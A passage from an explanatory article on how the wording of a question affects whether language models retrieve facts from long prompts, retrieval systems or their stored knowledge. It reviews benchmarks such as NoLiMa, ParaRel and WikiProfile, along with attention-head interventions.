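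For anyone who just needs a separator, the paper recommends the newline or the exclamation mark, which did well across the models. The newline may do well because it is common in training data. In one public training set, it made up 67% of the separators counted. That doesn't explain the exclamation mark, which isn't on the paper's list of common separators.

### Words that the question and the fact share

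An attention head can match a question to a fact most easily when both contain the same word, because the two tokens start from the same vector. The question "What drug allergies does this patient have?" shares the word "allergies" with the line "Allergies: penicillin". If a nurse instead asks which antibiotics would be unsafe, the question shares no word with that line, and the model has to connect penicillin with antibiotics and allergies with safety before any head can match the question to the line.

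In most needle tests, the question shares words with the needle. For example, the question about what to do in San Francisco repeats the city's name from the needle. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that removes this overlap. One of its needles states that a character named Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model must know that the opera house is in Dresden. A harder version asks about Saxony, the state that Dresden is in, which adds another step.

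In short prompts, GPT-4o correctly answered 99.3% of questions that required it to link places, such as an opera house and Dresden. In prompts of 32,000 tokens, it answered 69.7% correctly. Its score on short prompts shows that it knew the links, so lack of knowledge can't explain the drop. Modarressi and colleagues also asked Llama-3.3-70B direct questions that repeated the wording of the fact in the prompt, and its accuracy stayed close to perfect at 32,000 tokens. Whether a model finds a fact in a long prompt can therefore depend on how the question is worded, though a question about Dresden also requires an inference that one about the opera house doesn't.

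The wording of the fact also matters. NoLiMa contains two versions of each needle, one with the character first ("Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House") and one with the landmark first ("The Semper Opera House is next to where Yuki lives"). Models did worse on the second version, although it means the same. This may be because attention only reaches backward. In the first version, the vectors at "Opera House" can already contain Yuki's name, so a head that attends to the landmark can retrieve the name with it. In the second, the name comes after the landmark, so the head must also locate that later position.

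*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports results for two small models. As the prompt grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on NoLiMa fell from 36.7% to 17.2%, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. On an ordinary question-answering test, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell much less over the same range, from 86.4% to 77.0%. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tests differ in more than how many words the question shares with the prompt. Results from such small models are also weak evidence of how the strongest models of 2026 would do.

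### Position and length

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) found that the models of the time used facts best near the beginning or end of a prompt and worst in between. NoLiMa suggests that position is only part of the problem. In long prompts, accuracy still dipped in the middle when the question needed one step of inference, but when it needed two, a longer prompt lowered accuracy almost everywhere, including near the ends. Moving the allergy line to the end of the record might therefore help with a one-step question but do little for a two-step one.

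The study of the two Qwen models tested a method that changes how position enters attention by adjusting the rotary position encoding according to the question. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on NoLiMa rose from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens, and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000. The text and questions were unchanged, so the model must already have been able to answer many of the questions it had missed. For Qwen3-4B at 32,000 tokens the gain was small, from 4.0% to 8.3%.

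Large models also lose accuracy in long prompts, and the loss appears on tests other than NoLiMa. Chroma, which sells a search database, tested 18 models for its 2025 report *Context Rot*, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They became less reliable as the input grew, even though models of that generation scored almost perfectly on the standard needle test. Chroma has a commercial interest in shorter prompts because its product selects what goes into them, but its result agrees with the academic ones.

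A longer prompt adds competitors, whose effect on the softmax was described above, and moves the fact further from the question. Length may also hurt for reasons unrelated to finding the fact, as the title of *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) suggests. A test that scores only the answer can't separate these effects. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) therefore adapts NoLiMa so that the model must also cite the needle that supports its answer, in texts of up to a million characters. If the model cites the right needle but answers wrongly, it found the fact but did not use it properly. Another variant adds a second needle that contradicts general knowledge, to test whether the model follows the prompt or its training.

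### Similar passages

The content of the extra text matters more than its length. When Modarressi and colleagues added sentences that repeated the question's key word but had no bearing on the answer, such as a mention of a newspaper article about Dresden, accuracy fell further. The shared word normally helps an attention head find the fact, but here it leads the head to the wrong sentence.

*UNREAL* (2026) tested the same effect with the amount of text held constant. Each prompt contained the passage with the answer and other passages from NoLiMa, which were either random or ones a search method had picked as relevant to the question. The relevant-looking passages lowered the score more than the same number of random ones, and the gap grew as more were added. This agrees with the score margins that Gao and colleagues measured.

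Both conditions also arise in practice. A hospital that gives a model the patient's whole record adds mostly random competitors, such as billing codes and appointment times. One that uses a search system to select the ten passages closest to "drug allergies" removes most of the text, but the remaining passages are the kind that compete with the answer, such as a note about a family member's allergy or one saying that an allergy was ruled out. Selecting passages can still improve results. On LOFT, another benchmark for long prompts, *UNREAL* reports that reading a selection of passages gave better results than reading the full text, whatever the size of the selection.

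Other ways of shortening the text can lower accuracy. The Qwen study also tested LLMLingua-2, a program that compresses a prompt by deleting words it rates as unimportant. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at 4,000 tokens fell from 36.7% to 29.8% on NoLiMa and from 86.4% to 56.2% on the ordinary question-answering test, presumably because the program deleted words that the answer depended on.

### The heads that fetch the fact change during the answer

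A model can also lose a fact partway through an answer, because different heads copy different tokens of the fact. In the five models Lin and colleagues tested, the sets of heads active at consecutive tokens had an average overlap of only 0.28 to 0.51. Their overlap with a fixed list of the 20 strongest heads was also low, between 0.18 and 0.46.

Other heads can partly compensate. When Lin and colleagues masked five or more of the active heads in Llama, new heads began to copy the token, and on average between 4.5 and 7 of these came from the fixed list. Accuracy still fell from 100% to zero by the time they had masked 20. The damage might be smaller on other tasks, because their needle was a "magic word" consisting of a long random string, and an answer counted only if every character was right. The model can't guess the next piece of a random string, but once it has written "penic", it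 can easily complete "penicillin" without looking back at the record.

The same pattern appeared on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several places. Lin and colleagues used a looser definition here, counting a head as active if it gave enough attention to the supporting facts. They let each model see only the parts of the text that five of its heads attended to. When the heads were chosen again during the answer, Llama-3.1-8B got 45.6% of the answers exactly right, compared with 39.8% for five fixed heads and 27.2% for five random ones. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B did better with fixed heads, getting 42.8% right compared with 38.4% when the heads were chosen again. Lin and colleagues suggest this is because the model has so few heads that each must serve several functions.

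They also showed that the model's last hidden vector contains information about which heads are copying. A small network given this vector identified those heads with an F1 score of 0.80 to 0.86, where 1 means no missed heads and no false alarms. A rewording that changes the vector may therefore also change which heads copy, but the study did not compare different wordings of a question, so this remains open.

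### When the model finds the fact but does not answer

A model may also locate a fact and still reply that the text has no answer. In November 2023 Greg Kamradt ran his needle test on Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model that accepted prompts of 200,000 tokens. He inserted the sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park into essays about startups. Claude often replied that the essays did not give a definitive answer.

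Anthropic's *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*, published that December, reported that adding one sentence raised the score from 27% to 98%. Anthropic placed the sentence, "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:", at the start of Claude's reply, so the model had to continue from it. Anthropic attributed the original failures to the model's reluctance to answer from a remark about sandwiches that looked out of place in an essay on startups. It had trained the model to avoid claims that a document did not support.

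In support of this, Anthropic inserted a sentence declaring a "National Needle Hunting Day" into an American spending bill. Claude mentioned the sentence but would not accept that the holiday was real, so it had clearly found the fact. Anthropic also asked about a sentence that was already part of the essays, and reports that with the original prompt, Claude answered correctly wherever the sentence appeared. But Anthropic claims that the added opening improved results on this question to between 90% and 95%. The two statements can't both be right, because a perfect score can't be improved.

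The added opening also changed more than the wording, since it directed the model to look for a sentence and made it awkward to reply that there was none. It may have helped the retrieval heads as well, because the natural way to continue from those words is to copy a sentence from the text. Anthropic's figures can't separate this effect from reduced reluctance, and they concern a model that is nearly three years old. But the case shows why the reply "there are none in the record" is weak evidence that a model failed to find the allergy line.

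### When a search system chooses the passages

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a separate search program, the retriever, selects passages that seem relevant to the question, and the language model uses them to answer. If rewording the question makes the retriever miss the passage containing a fact, that fact never reaches the prompt and the model cannot attend to it. In *Out of Style*, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They reworded 5,000 questions from each of four datasets in five ways and tested two retrievers and nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model received the top five passages.

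They counted an answer as correct if it contained one of the accepted answers anywhere in its text. The last column shows the relative loss of accuracy with ModernBERT, the better of the two retrievers, averaged over the nine models and four datasets:

| Rewording | Example | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into Afrikaans and back | "Which company is HMS Blankney produced by?" becomes "What company is producing HMS Blankey?" | 28% |
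| Less readable | "The new movie" becomes "the upcoming cinematic production" | 16% |
| Typing errors | "become extinct" becomes "ecome extinct" | 13% |
| Less formal | "Who is the author of Dolores Claiborne?" becomes "Hey, do you happen to know who wrote Dolores Claiborne?" | 12% |
| More polite | The question begins "Would you be so kind as to share" | 7% |

Part of the largest figure, 28%, probably reflects damaged names rather than a different sentence structure. In the first example, translation changed the name of the ship, and with it the question. Cao and colleagues had two people check 250 rewordings, and between 86.7% and 100% kept their meaning, depending on the type. But their rule for translations and typing errors allowed up to two changed characters in a name, so "HMS Blankey" would pass. A retriever that has to find one ship among millions of passages may well fail because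 of a single missing letter.

The scoring method matters even more than the rewording. The average loss was 41% when an answer had to match an accepted one exactly, and 17% under the more lenient rule. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, polite wording lowered the exact-match score by 45% but the lenient score by less than 10%. The models mostly still answered polite questions correctly, but in longer sentences.

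Much of the loss came from the retriever. Across all rewordings, the retrieval score for the top five passages fell by 13% with ModernBERT and by 17% with the older Contriever. Often the right passages had only moved down the list. Typing errors lowered Contriever's score by 22% for the top five passages but by only 12% for the top hundred. Passing more passages to the model would recover some of these facts, but it would also add more competing text to the prompt. Cao and colleagues instead added a second program that re-sorts the passages before they reach the model. This improved answers to reworded questions by 8.5% and to the original questions by 1.8%, but answers to the reworded questions were still worse.

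Some rewordings hurt larger language models somewhat less. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works of varying fame, the loss from less readable questions was 22% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 16% for the 72-billion-parameter version. Cao and colleagues report that the loss from translation grew with model size, but with ModernBERT it rose only slightly on PopQA, from 32.9% to 33.7%, and fell on the other three datasets.

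When they asked the PopQA questions without any passages, the rewordings lowered accuracy by 11% on average, compared with 23% when a retriever supplied passages. Making a question less formal had almost no effect without passages. The retriever seems to account for much of the difference. The remaining 11% arose because some of the model's stored facts became harder to recall when the question changed, since the model had nothing else to answer from and a failed search or a missed line in the prompt was impossible.

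## Why does the wording of a question decide whether a stored fact comes out?

To produce a stored fact, a model must identify the subject of the question and which of the many facts stored about that subject is wanted. Rewording a question usually keeps the subject's name but changes the words that specify the fact. This can weaken the internal signal that directs the answer-extraction heads to the right fact. Wording has large effects in older and smaller models. In the strongest models tested so far, two clear phrasings of a question succeed about equally often, while the rarity of the fact and the direction of the question matter a good deal.

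### Early tests of consistency

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), Elazar, Kassner and colleagues tested whether models give the same answer when only the wording of a factual question changes. Their benchmark, ParaRel, contains 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations. For example, a model should complete both "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on" with "Showtime". Graduate students who checked a sample accepted 95.5% of the paraphrases.

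ParaRel compares a model's answers pair by pair. With n wordings there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so

consistency = pairs with the same answer / (n(n − 1) / 2)

Suppose a model answers "Showtime" to three wordings of the Homeland question and "HBO" to a fourth. The answers match for three of the six pairs of wordings, so consistency is 50%. If one of ten wordings got a different answer from the rest, 36 of the 45 pairs would match, and consistency would be 80%. Consistency doesn't depend on correctness, so a program that always gives the most common answer for a relation scores 100%, although it is right only 23% of the time.

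BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, well-known models of the time that fill in a blank instead of continuing a text, scored between 50% and 61% for consistency. This was poor, especially as the test limited them to possible answers for each relation, such as the names of channels. The most consistent of them, BERT-large, gave the right answer to at least one wording for 65.7% of the facts, but to every wording for only 29.5%. The wording therefore decided whether the answer was right for about 36% of the facts. These figures are averages over relations, which differed widely.

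Two years later Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, repeated the test with newer models. They first removed facts with more than one listed answer, such as the maker of the SNES-CD, a games console for which the data named both Sony and Nintendo. They tested Meta's LLaMA in four sizes, and Atlas, a model that looks up 20 Wikipedia passages before each answer. All figures are percentages:

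| Model | Consistency | Right with the original wording | Right with every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 60 | 48 | 29 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 67 | 67 | 36 |
| LLaMA, 65 billion parameters | 71 | 75 | 43 |
| Atlas-base, without passages | 60 | 41 | 24 |
| Atlas-base, with passages | 74 | 80 | 42 |
| Atlas-large, with passages | 77 | 81 | 47 |

Making LLaMA nine times larger raised its consistency by only four points. The largest version answered 75% of the questions correctly in their original wording but only 43% correctly in every wording. Atlas-base did about as well with 330 million parameters, roughly one two-hundredth as many. The paper gives this ratio as one ninetieth, which doesn't match its own figures. But Atlas retrieves passages that turn stored recall into context recall, so the gain doesn't mean that its stored facts had become easier to reach. Without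 passages, Atlas-base was no more consistent than BERT-large, though it hadn't been trained to work without them.

Some of the inconsistency came from clumsy sentences. ParaRel inserts names into fixed patterns, which can produce "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh" instead of "died in Edinburgh". Every model that Hagström and colleagues tested was sensitive to such unidiomatic wording. A person would understand either sentence, so a model that changes its answer is still unreliable, but the measured inconsistency rates are higher than they would be with well-written questions. The scoring also inflates the rates a little, for instance by treating "Glasgow" and "Scotland" as conflicting birthplaces.

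### Stored but not recalled

A model that gives a wrong answer under every wording may never have learned the fact, or it may have stored it but failed to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these cases apart by testing 13 models, including versions of Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One of these facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the band Love and Money.

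For each question they sampled eight answers, and another model graded them. The question's grade is

g = c / (c + i)

where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones, leaving out the few answers that the grader could not clearly mark. The model passes if g is above one half, so a single unlucky answer makes no difference.

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two prompts that recreate the original Wikipedia context. One prompt gives the article's text up to the answer and asks the model to continue. The other gives the same context but ends with a question. A fact counts as known only if the model passes all four questions asked without that context. Two are direct questions, which ask for the name that comes later in the source text (here, the bassist). The other two are reverse questions, which ask for the name that comes earlier (the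 band). Each direction has one question close to Wikipedia's wording and one in more natural language.

The models also answered the four questions with and without thinking, which means writing intermediate text before the answer. The table shows percentages of all facts, and the last three columns add up to the first, apart from rounding:

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Encoded but not known |
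|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma3-27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma3-1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 26% to 34% of them (25% to 33% in the paper's introduction). In Google's Gemma3 family, larger models had encoded far more facts, but they also had a larger share of facts that they had encoded and could not recall. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall is now the main obstacle for leading models and that storage is nearly solved, at least for facts on Wikipedia.

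Part of this gap follows from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two prompts, but as known only if it passes all four questions. A model that passed each question for 92% of facts, with independent misses, would pass all four for only 72%. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions for 74%, but all four for only about 65%. On the direct questions alone, it would fail for 17% of its encoded facts, about half the failure rate under the four-question rule.

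Reversing a question changes its meaning, because it asks for a different answer, but the result still shows how closely recall depends on the information in the question. Earlier research called this weakness the reversal curse and often explained it as a failure to store the fact in both directions. Calderon and colleagues disagree, because reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when models could choose from four options, and were easier for nine of the 13 models. They take this as evidence that the models had stored the association in both directions but could not recall it.

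But multiple choice may let the model avoid recalling the fact in reverse. If "Love and Money" is one of the options, the model can start from the band and recall its bassist, as it would for the direct question. A model could therefore answer the multiple-choice question correctly even if it stored the fact in only one direction.

Rare facts were also harder to recall. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. It could recall 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most visited pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least visited.

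### Does phrasing alone matter?

The four questions vary in both direction and phrasing, so the overall failure rate doesn't show the effect of phrasing alone. To test that, Calderon and colleagues compared success on the question close to Wikipedia's wording with success on the natural version. One natural question was "Which band was formed by Bobby Paterson with three guys from Friends Again?" The version closer to Wikipedia was more formal and called the three guys "former members". They ran 104 comparisons, covering the 13 models with and without thinking, both directions, and open and multiple-choice questions. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant difference in any comparison.

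This result does not necessarily contradict ParaRel, because the two studies measure different things. ParaRel measures whether the answer to each question stays the same across phrasings, while the 104 tests compare overall success rates. Suppose a model gets 1,600 of 2,000 facts right with each phrasing, but 100 facts are right only with the formal phrasing and another 100 only with the natural one. The success rates would be identical, so the tests would not detect that 10% of the answers had flipped. The correction for multiple tests was also strict. If the tests treated the two phrasings as independent samples, a model with a success rate of about 80% would have needed a gap of nearly five percentage points for a single comparison to be significant after the correction.

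The rewordings were also cleaner than ParaRel's, which include sentences that no careful writer would produce. Calderon and colleagues used a search engine to look for questions with more than one possible answer, and if any question about a fact failed this check, they discarded the fact. A fluent rewording seems to have little effect on the overall success rate of stored recall, which agrees with Cao and colleagues' finding that less formal wording made almost no difference when models answered without passages. These tests don't show how often a fluent rewording flips individual answers in the strongest models.

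### The path from the question to the stored answer

Later work on stored recall mostly builds on the path that Geva and colleagues traced. A rewording can interfere with each of its three steps in a different way, as the prompt "The capital city of Japan is" shows:

1. The early layers add associations such as Tokyo, the Japanese language and kimonos to the vector at "Japan". A misspelt or mistranslated name can disrupt this step, but rewording the rest of the question affects it only through words that come before the name. "The capital city of Japan is" places the task before the name, and "Japan's capital city is" places it after.
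2. The relation, here "capital city", reaches the last position. This step depends directly on the words that a paraphrase replaces.
3. The answer-extraction heads write "Tokyo". If the information about the relation is weak, they may write another attribute of Japan instead.

The relation matters so much because the right answer initially ranks far down among the attributes in the subject's vector, and information from the question has to raise it above the others.

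This also suggests why reverse questions are harder. "Which band did Bobby Paterson form?" makes a little-known bassist the subject, so the early layers have to add the band's name to his. Training on an article about the band may have taught the model to add his name to the band's, but not the reverse. Neither Geva and colleagues nor Calderon and colleagues, who built the WikiProfile benchmark, tested this explanation directly.

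### Heads that name the task

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked inside language models for information about the task a prompt sets. They used 17 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, a product's manufacturer or the opposite of a word. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and they repeated parts of the analysis on 12 others. On the antonym task, changing the wording of the prompt changed accuracy by up to a factor of four, even for the same words.

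The logit lens is a method for finding out what a head contributes. It treats the head's output as if it were the model's final vector and lists the words that would then be most probable. Under this method, some heads produced the answer, such as "Tokyo", and others produced a description of the task. For "The capital city of Japan is", one head's top words were forms of "cities" and "towns". For "The antonym of push is", another head produced "opposite" and "reverse".

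To identify these lexical task heads, Yang and colleagues listed words that describe each task. A head qualifies for a prompt if at least one of its top ten words is on the list, and for a style of prompt if this happens in at least 10% of the prompts in that style. The 10% threshold is lenient. The choice of words is also subjective, so three other language models wrote their own lists as a check, and these led to comparable sets of heads.

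The study compared instruction prompts, which state the task ("The capital city of Japan is"), with example prompts, which only show it ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). Among prompts that the model answered correctly, the two styles shared on average 73% of the lexical task heads for a given task. The heads also worked the same way in both styles. For example, head 25 in layer 16 produced "cities" for capitals whether the prompt gave an instruction or examples, and it produced "companies" when the task was to name a manufacturer.

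Because an overlap doesn't prove that the lexical task heads matter for the answer, Yang and colleagues tested them with activation patching. They recorded the heads' average output over many prompts for a task, multiplied it by a chosen factor, and inserted it into a bare prompt such as "Japan:", which doesn't say what the question is. Averaging over many countries removes most of the information about any particular capital, so the patch conveys the task and not the answer.

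The patch made the model name the capital more often, and the effect was similar whether the recorded outputs came from instruction prompts or example prompts. Outputs recorded from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have this effect, even though the two tasks share some heads. The effect therefore depends on the content of the heads' outputs as well as on their amplification.

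Depending on the task, the patch restored between 10% and 90% of the model's performance. For tasks near the lower end, most of the information about the task must take other routes. One is the function vector, a signal that also makes a model carry out a task but doesn't translate into words that describe it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the heads that produce function vectors are largely different from the lexical task heads. Earlier research cited by Yang and colleagues found that instruction prompts and example prompts also use mostly different function-vector heads.

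### Weak signals and repaired prompts

If wording affects recall through lexical task heads, failed prompts should activate them less. Prompts that led to correct answers did activate more of these heads, and the heads' output vectors were longer on average. In 14 of the 17 tasks, adding examples to the prompt raised accuracy along with the number or strength of the active heads. This correlation doesn't show that the heads caused the improvement, since examples also help in other ways, such as by showing the expected format.

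To test for a causal effect, Yang and colleagues took prompts that had produced wrong answers and replaced the outputs of the lexical task heads with the average outputs from successful prompts, multiplied by increasing factors. Some of the failed prompts then produced the right answer, so the model had stored those facts, and a stronger task signal was enough to bring them out.

The same experiment linked the task heads to the answer-extraction heads, which Yang and colleagues identified in the same way as the task heads, except that the correct answer had to be among the top ten words. When they strengthened the task signal, more answer-extraction heads produced the right answer, and each one pushed the model further toward it. This fits the path that Geva and colleagues described, and shows that the strength of the information about the relation matters as well as its presence.

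The experiment shows that additional signal can repair a prompt, but not that a weak signal caused the failure. The patch replaced the heads' outputs with an amplified average, so it may have compensated for a fault elsewhere. The sample also contained only failures, so accuracy started at zero and could not fall. The earlier comparison with the currency task is better evidence that the content of the signal makes the difference.

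In a related test, Yang and colleagues amplified heads that name the programming language Python while the model was completing JavaScript code. In one example, a factor of 1 changed nothing, and a factor of 6 made the model write Python. At a factor of 10, the signal was too strong, and the model mostly repeated the word "Python".

None of these measurements shows directly that a rewording moved attention. Yang and colleagues measured head output, which is a mixture of value vectors weighted by attention. That output can shrink because the attention weights moved to less informative tokens or because the value vectors changed.

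### When another task competes

A prompt can also fail because it activates a different task, or because its signal for the right task is too weak. Yang and colleagues give an example of the second kind of failure. When the model should name the manufacturer of the Bluesmobile, the Dodge car from the film *The Blues Brothers*, it sometimes gives the film's title instead. The signal for "manufacturer" is too weak to overcome the car's strong association with the title.

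The model makes a different error when given "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", answering "America" instead of naming the manufacturer. The Hwasong-6 is a North Korean missile, so "North Korea" could be either its maker or its country of origin. Ambiguous prompts activated fewer heads for the manufacturer task, and activated them less strongly, than prompts with a clear example such as "Gmail: Google". The heads for the country task were more active.

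The result was even clearer on an artificial task in which the model had to pick the even number from a short list. When the examples were "[2, 5] → 2" and "[3, 4] → 4", only the even-number rule fitted, and the model was right 94% of the time. Reversing the second list to "[4, 3] → 4" made the examples also fit the rule "pick the first number", and accuracy fell to 0%.

However, the model's answers to the ambiguous prompts are not really mistakes, because the examples fit "pick the first number" as well as "pick the even number", and the scoring assumes one of them. These prompts also differ in meaning from the clear ones, so they are weak evidence about edits that preserve meaning. They do show how a paraphrase could produce an unwanted answer by making an unintended reading slightly more likely. In a hypothetical case, a nurse whose patient is allergic to penicillin asks "What kind of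 drug is amoxicillin?" The model may answer "an antibiotic", which is true but doesn't warn her about the allergy. If she asks "Which drug class does amoxicillin belong to?", it is more likely to answer "penicillins".

The same caution applies to some of the other comparisons. For the task of naming a musician's instrument, five of the six instructions list guitar, piano, violin and trumpet as the options, while the sixth lists none. One instruction for the manufacturer task is to name the company that owns the product, which may not be the company that makes it. Accuracy differs between such prompts partly because the questions are different or because some prompts give more information about the answer.

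The tasks are also unusually simple, because one or two words can describe each. A question about whether a drug is safe during pregnancy has no such label, and the logit lens would miss a task signal that doesn't correspond to words. The mechanism extends somewhat beyond single facts. In two-step tasks, such as finding the capital of the country where a park is located, amplifying the heads for both steps restored 12% to 50% of performance. The main results come from a model with 8 billion parameters, and the largest model that Yang and colleagues examined had 70 billion, so it is uncertain how much of the account applies to the leading models of 2026.

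### Facts a model can state but doesn't use

Sometimes a model states a fact correctly when asked for it directly, but does not use it to answer a question that depends on it. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" and also asked for the length of each river separately. The test covered ten kinds of quantity, from building heights to city populations, and models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

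Ranking the items by the numbers the models gave produced the right answer more often than asking the models to compare the items. The models could therefore produce the numbers, but their comparisons did not consistently depend on them. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave better numbers than some much larger models but did worse than those models on the comparisons.

Changing "the Danube or the Nile" to "the Nile or the Danube" does not change a question's meaning, yet the order of the names was the strongest misleading cue in every model tested. Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B was nearly twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model tended to choose. Models also tended to rate the better-known item as larger, but this effect was smaller.

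To separate these influences, Lehmann and colleagues selected questions so that each cue, including the model's own numbers, pointed to the right answer exactly half the time. This makes the comparison fair, but the questions are harder than average, so the order of names probably matters less in everyday use. Larger models relied more on their own numbers, especially when the numbers were accurate. For the smallest models, a simple formula based on name order, fame and word associations predicted the choice better than the models' own numbers.

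Models of all sizes used their stored numbers more when they reasoned step by step before answering. Once a model has written down both lengths, it can compare them by recalling them from the context instead of extracting two stored numbers at once.

### Why thinking helps stored recall

Thinking also helps with single facts that seem to need no reasoning. Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the model had encoded but could not recall directly. Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which reduced the gap from nine points to two. Gemini-3-Pro gained 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones.

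In models trained to think, thinking raised both the share of questions with at least one correct answer out of eight and the share with nearly all eight correct. More varied answers would raise the first share, by making a chance correct answer more likely, but not the second, so variety can't be the main reason for the improvement. In most of the Gemma3 models, which were only instructed to reason step by step, the first share rose and the second fell. Asking an ordinary model to think can therefore make its recall less reliable. This may be because the Gemma3 models weren't trained to think, but they also differ from the others in size and in the rest of their training.

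Thinking might also help by letting the model work out the answer from other facts. A model that has not stored where the band Oasis first played might recall that Oasis came from Manchester and name a well-known club there. But thinking recovered at most about 20% of the facts that a model had not encoded, a far smaller share than among the encoded ones. Calderon and colleagues therefore believe that thinking mainly helps the model reach the stored fact itself. They concede that the evidence isn't conclusive, because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to work it out.

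Calderon and colleagues' preferred explanation fits their definition of encoding, which counts a fact as encoded if the model recalls it when the prompt recreates the original context. A model that thinks before answering can write some of that context itself. Before naming the club, for example, it may write a few sentences about the band's early years in Manchester. Those sentences add names and relations that attention can use at the next step, and may supply the task signal that the question lacked. The researchers did not examine attention heads, so the link to lexical task heads is a conjecture.

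Thinking also seems to make recall less dependent on wording, though the study doesn't separate the effects of wording and direction here. A fact counted as known only if the model passed all four questions, and with thinking, GPT-5 met that standard for another 21.5% of the facts. But the model has to generate extra text for every question, even those it could have answered directly, because it can't reliably tell in advance which ones need thinking.

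## Is shifted attention the cause of the failure?

Changing a model's attention can make it fail to recall a fact, and reversing the change can restore its recall. It is much less certain that shifted attention causes a model to go from a right answer to a wrong one after an ordinary rewording. In the experiment that comes closest to testing this, restoring the model's original attention after typing errors were added to the input made its answers worse.

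In the allergy example, the nurse's wording got "penicillin" and her colleague's wording got "none in the record". Blaming attention for the difference involves three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The new wording moved attention away from the allergy line. Researchers can check this by recording the attention weights under both wordings. The drop should also be larger for questions whose answers flipped than for questions whose answers stayed the same.
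2. The loss of attention changed the answer. Testing this takes an intervention, such as forcing the colleague's attention weights on the model while it answers the nurse's question. If the claim is true, "penicillin" should disappear.
3. The other effects of the new wording would not have changed the answer by themselves. Rewording also alters value vectors and the output of the feed-forward layers. Researchers can leave all of that as the colleague's wording made it and restore only the nurse's attention weights. If the claim is true, "penicillin" should come back.

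Recorded attention weights can't establish that shifted attention causes the failure, because the model's leaning toward a wrong answer may instead cause the shift. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) point out in *Many Biases, One Circuit* that a head may attend to an answer option because the model is about to choose it. Similarly, a model may attend less to "penicillin" because it is already leaning toward "none in the record".

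### Removing and redirecting attention

Many studies intervene on attention without rewording the input, so they show how attention can affect an answer but not whether an edit shifts attention. In *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) masked retrieval heads, as Wu and colleagues had done earlier, while testing whether a model could retrieve a passphrase of five random characters hidden in text from old books. OLMo-2-7B, which has 1,024 heads, retrieved the passphrase every time. It never did so with its 87 retrieval heads masked, but masking 87 random heads made no difference.

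Masking removes a head's whole output, so this result doesn't show whether the attention weights or the values mattered. Another of Bayram's experiments comes closer to separating the two. Rotary position encoding rotates different entries of each query and key at different speeds. Zeroing the 32 slowest-rotating of the 128 entries in the retrieval heads lowered recall from 1.00 to 0.18, while zeroing 32 random entries left it at 0.98. Queries and keys affect a head's output only through the attention weights, so the drop in recall must have come from changes in those weights.

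Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, changed the weights directly. They used RecurrentGemma-2B, a hybrid model from Google that combines attention layers with recurrent layers, which compress earlier text into a summary of fixed size. The model first read a prompt containing the needle about Dolores Park in the normal way. While it wrote its answer, Michalak and Abreu controlled which parts of the prompt its attention could use:

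| Attention while writing the answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50.3% |
| Only the needle | 85.7% |
| Everything except the needle | 3.7% |
| Only the needle, with equal weight on each of its tokens | 3.7% |

Each score is an average of marks from 0 to 5 for how much of the needle the model reproduced, not a percentage of correct answers. Removing the competing text helped a great deal. When the needle was hidden, the recurrent layers could hardly make up for it.

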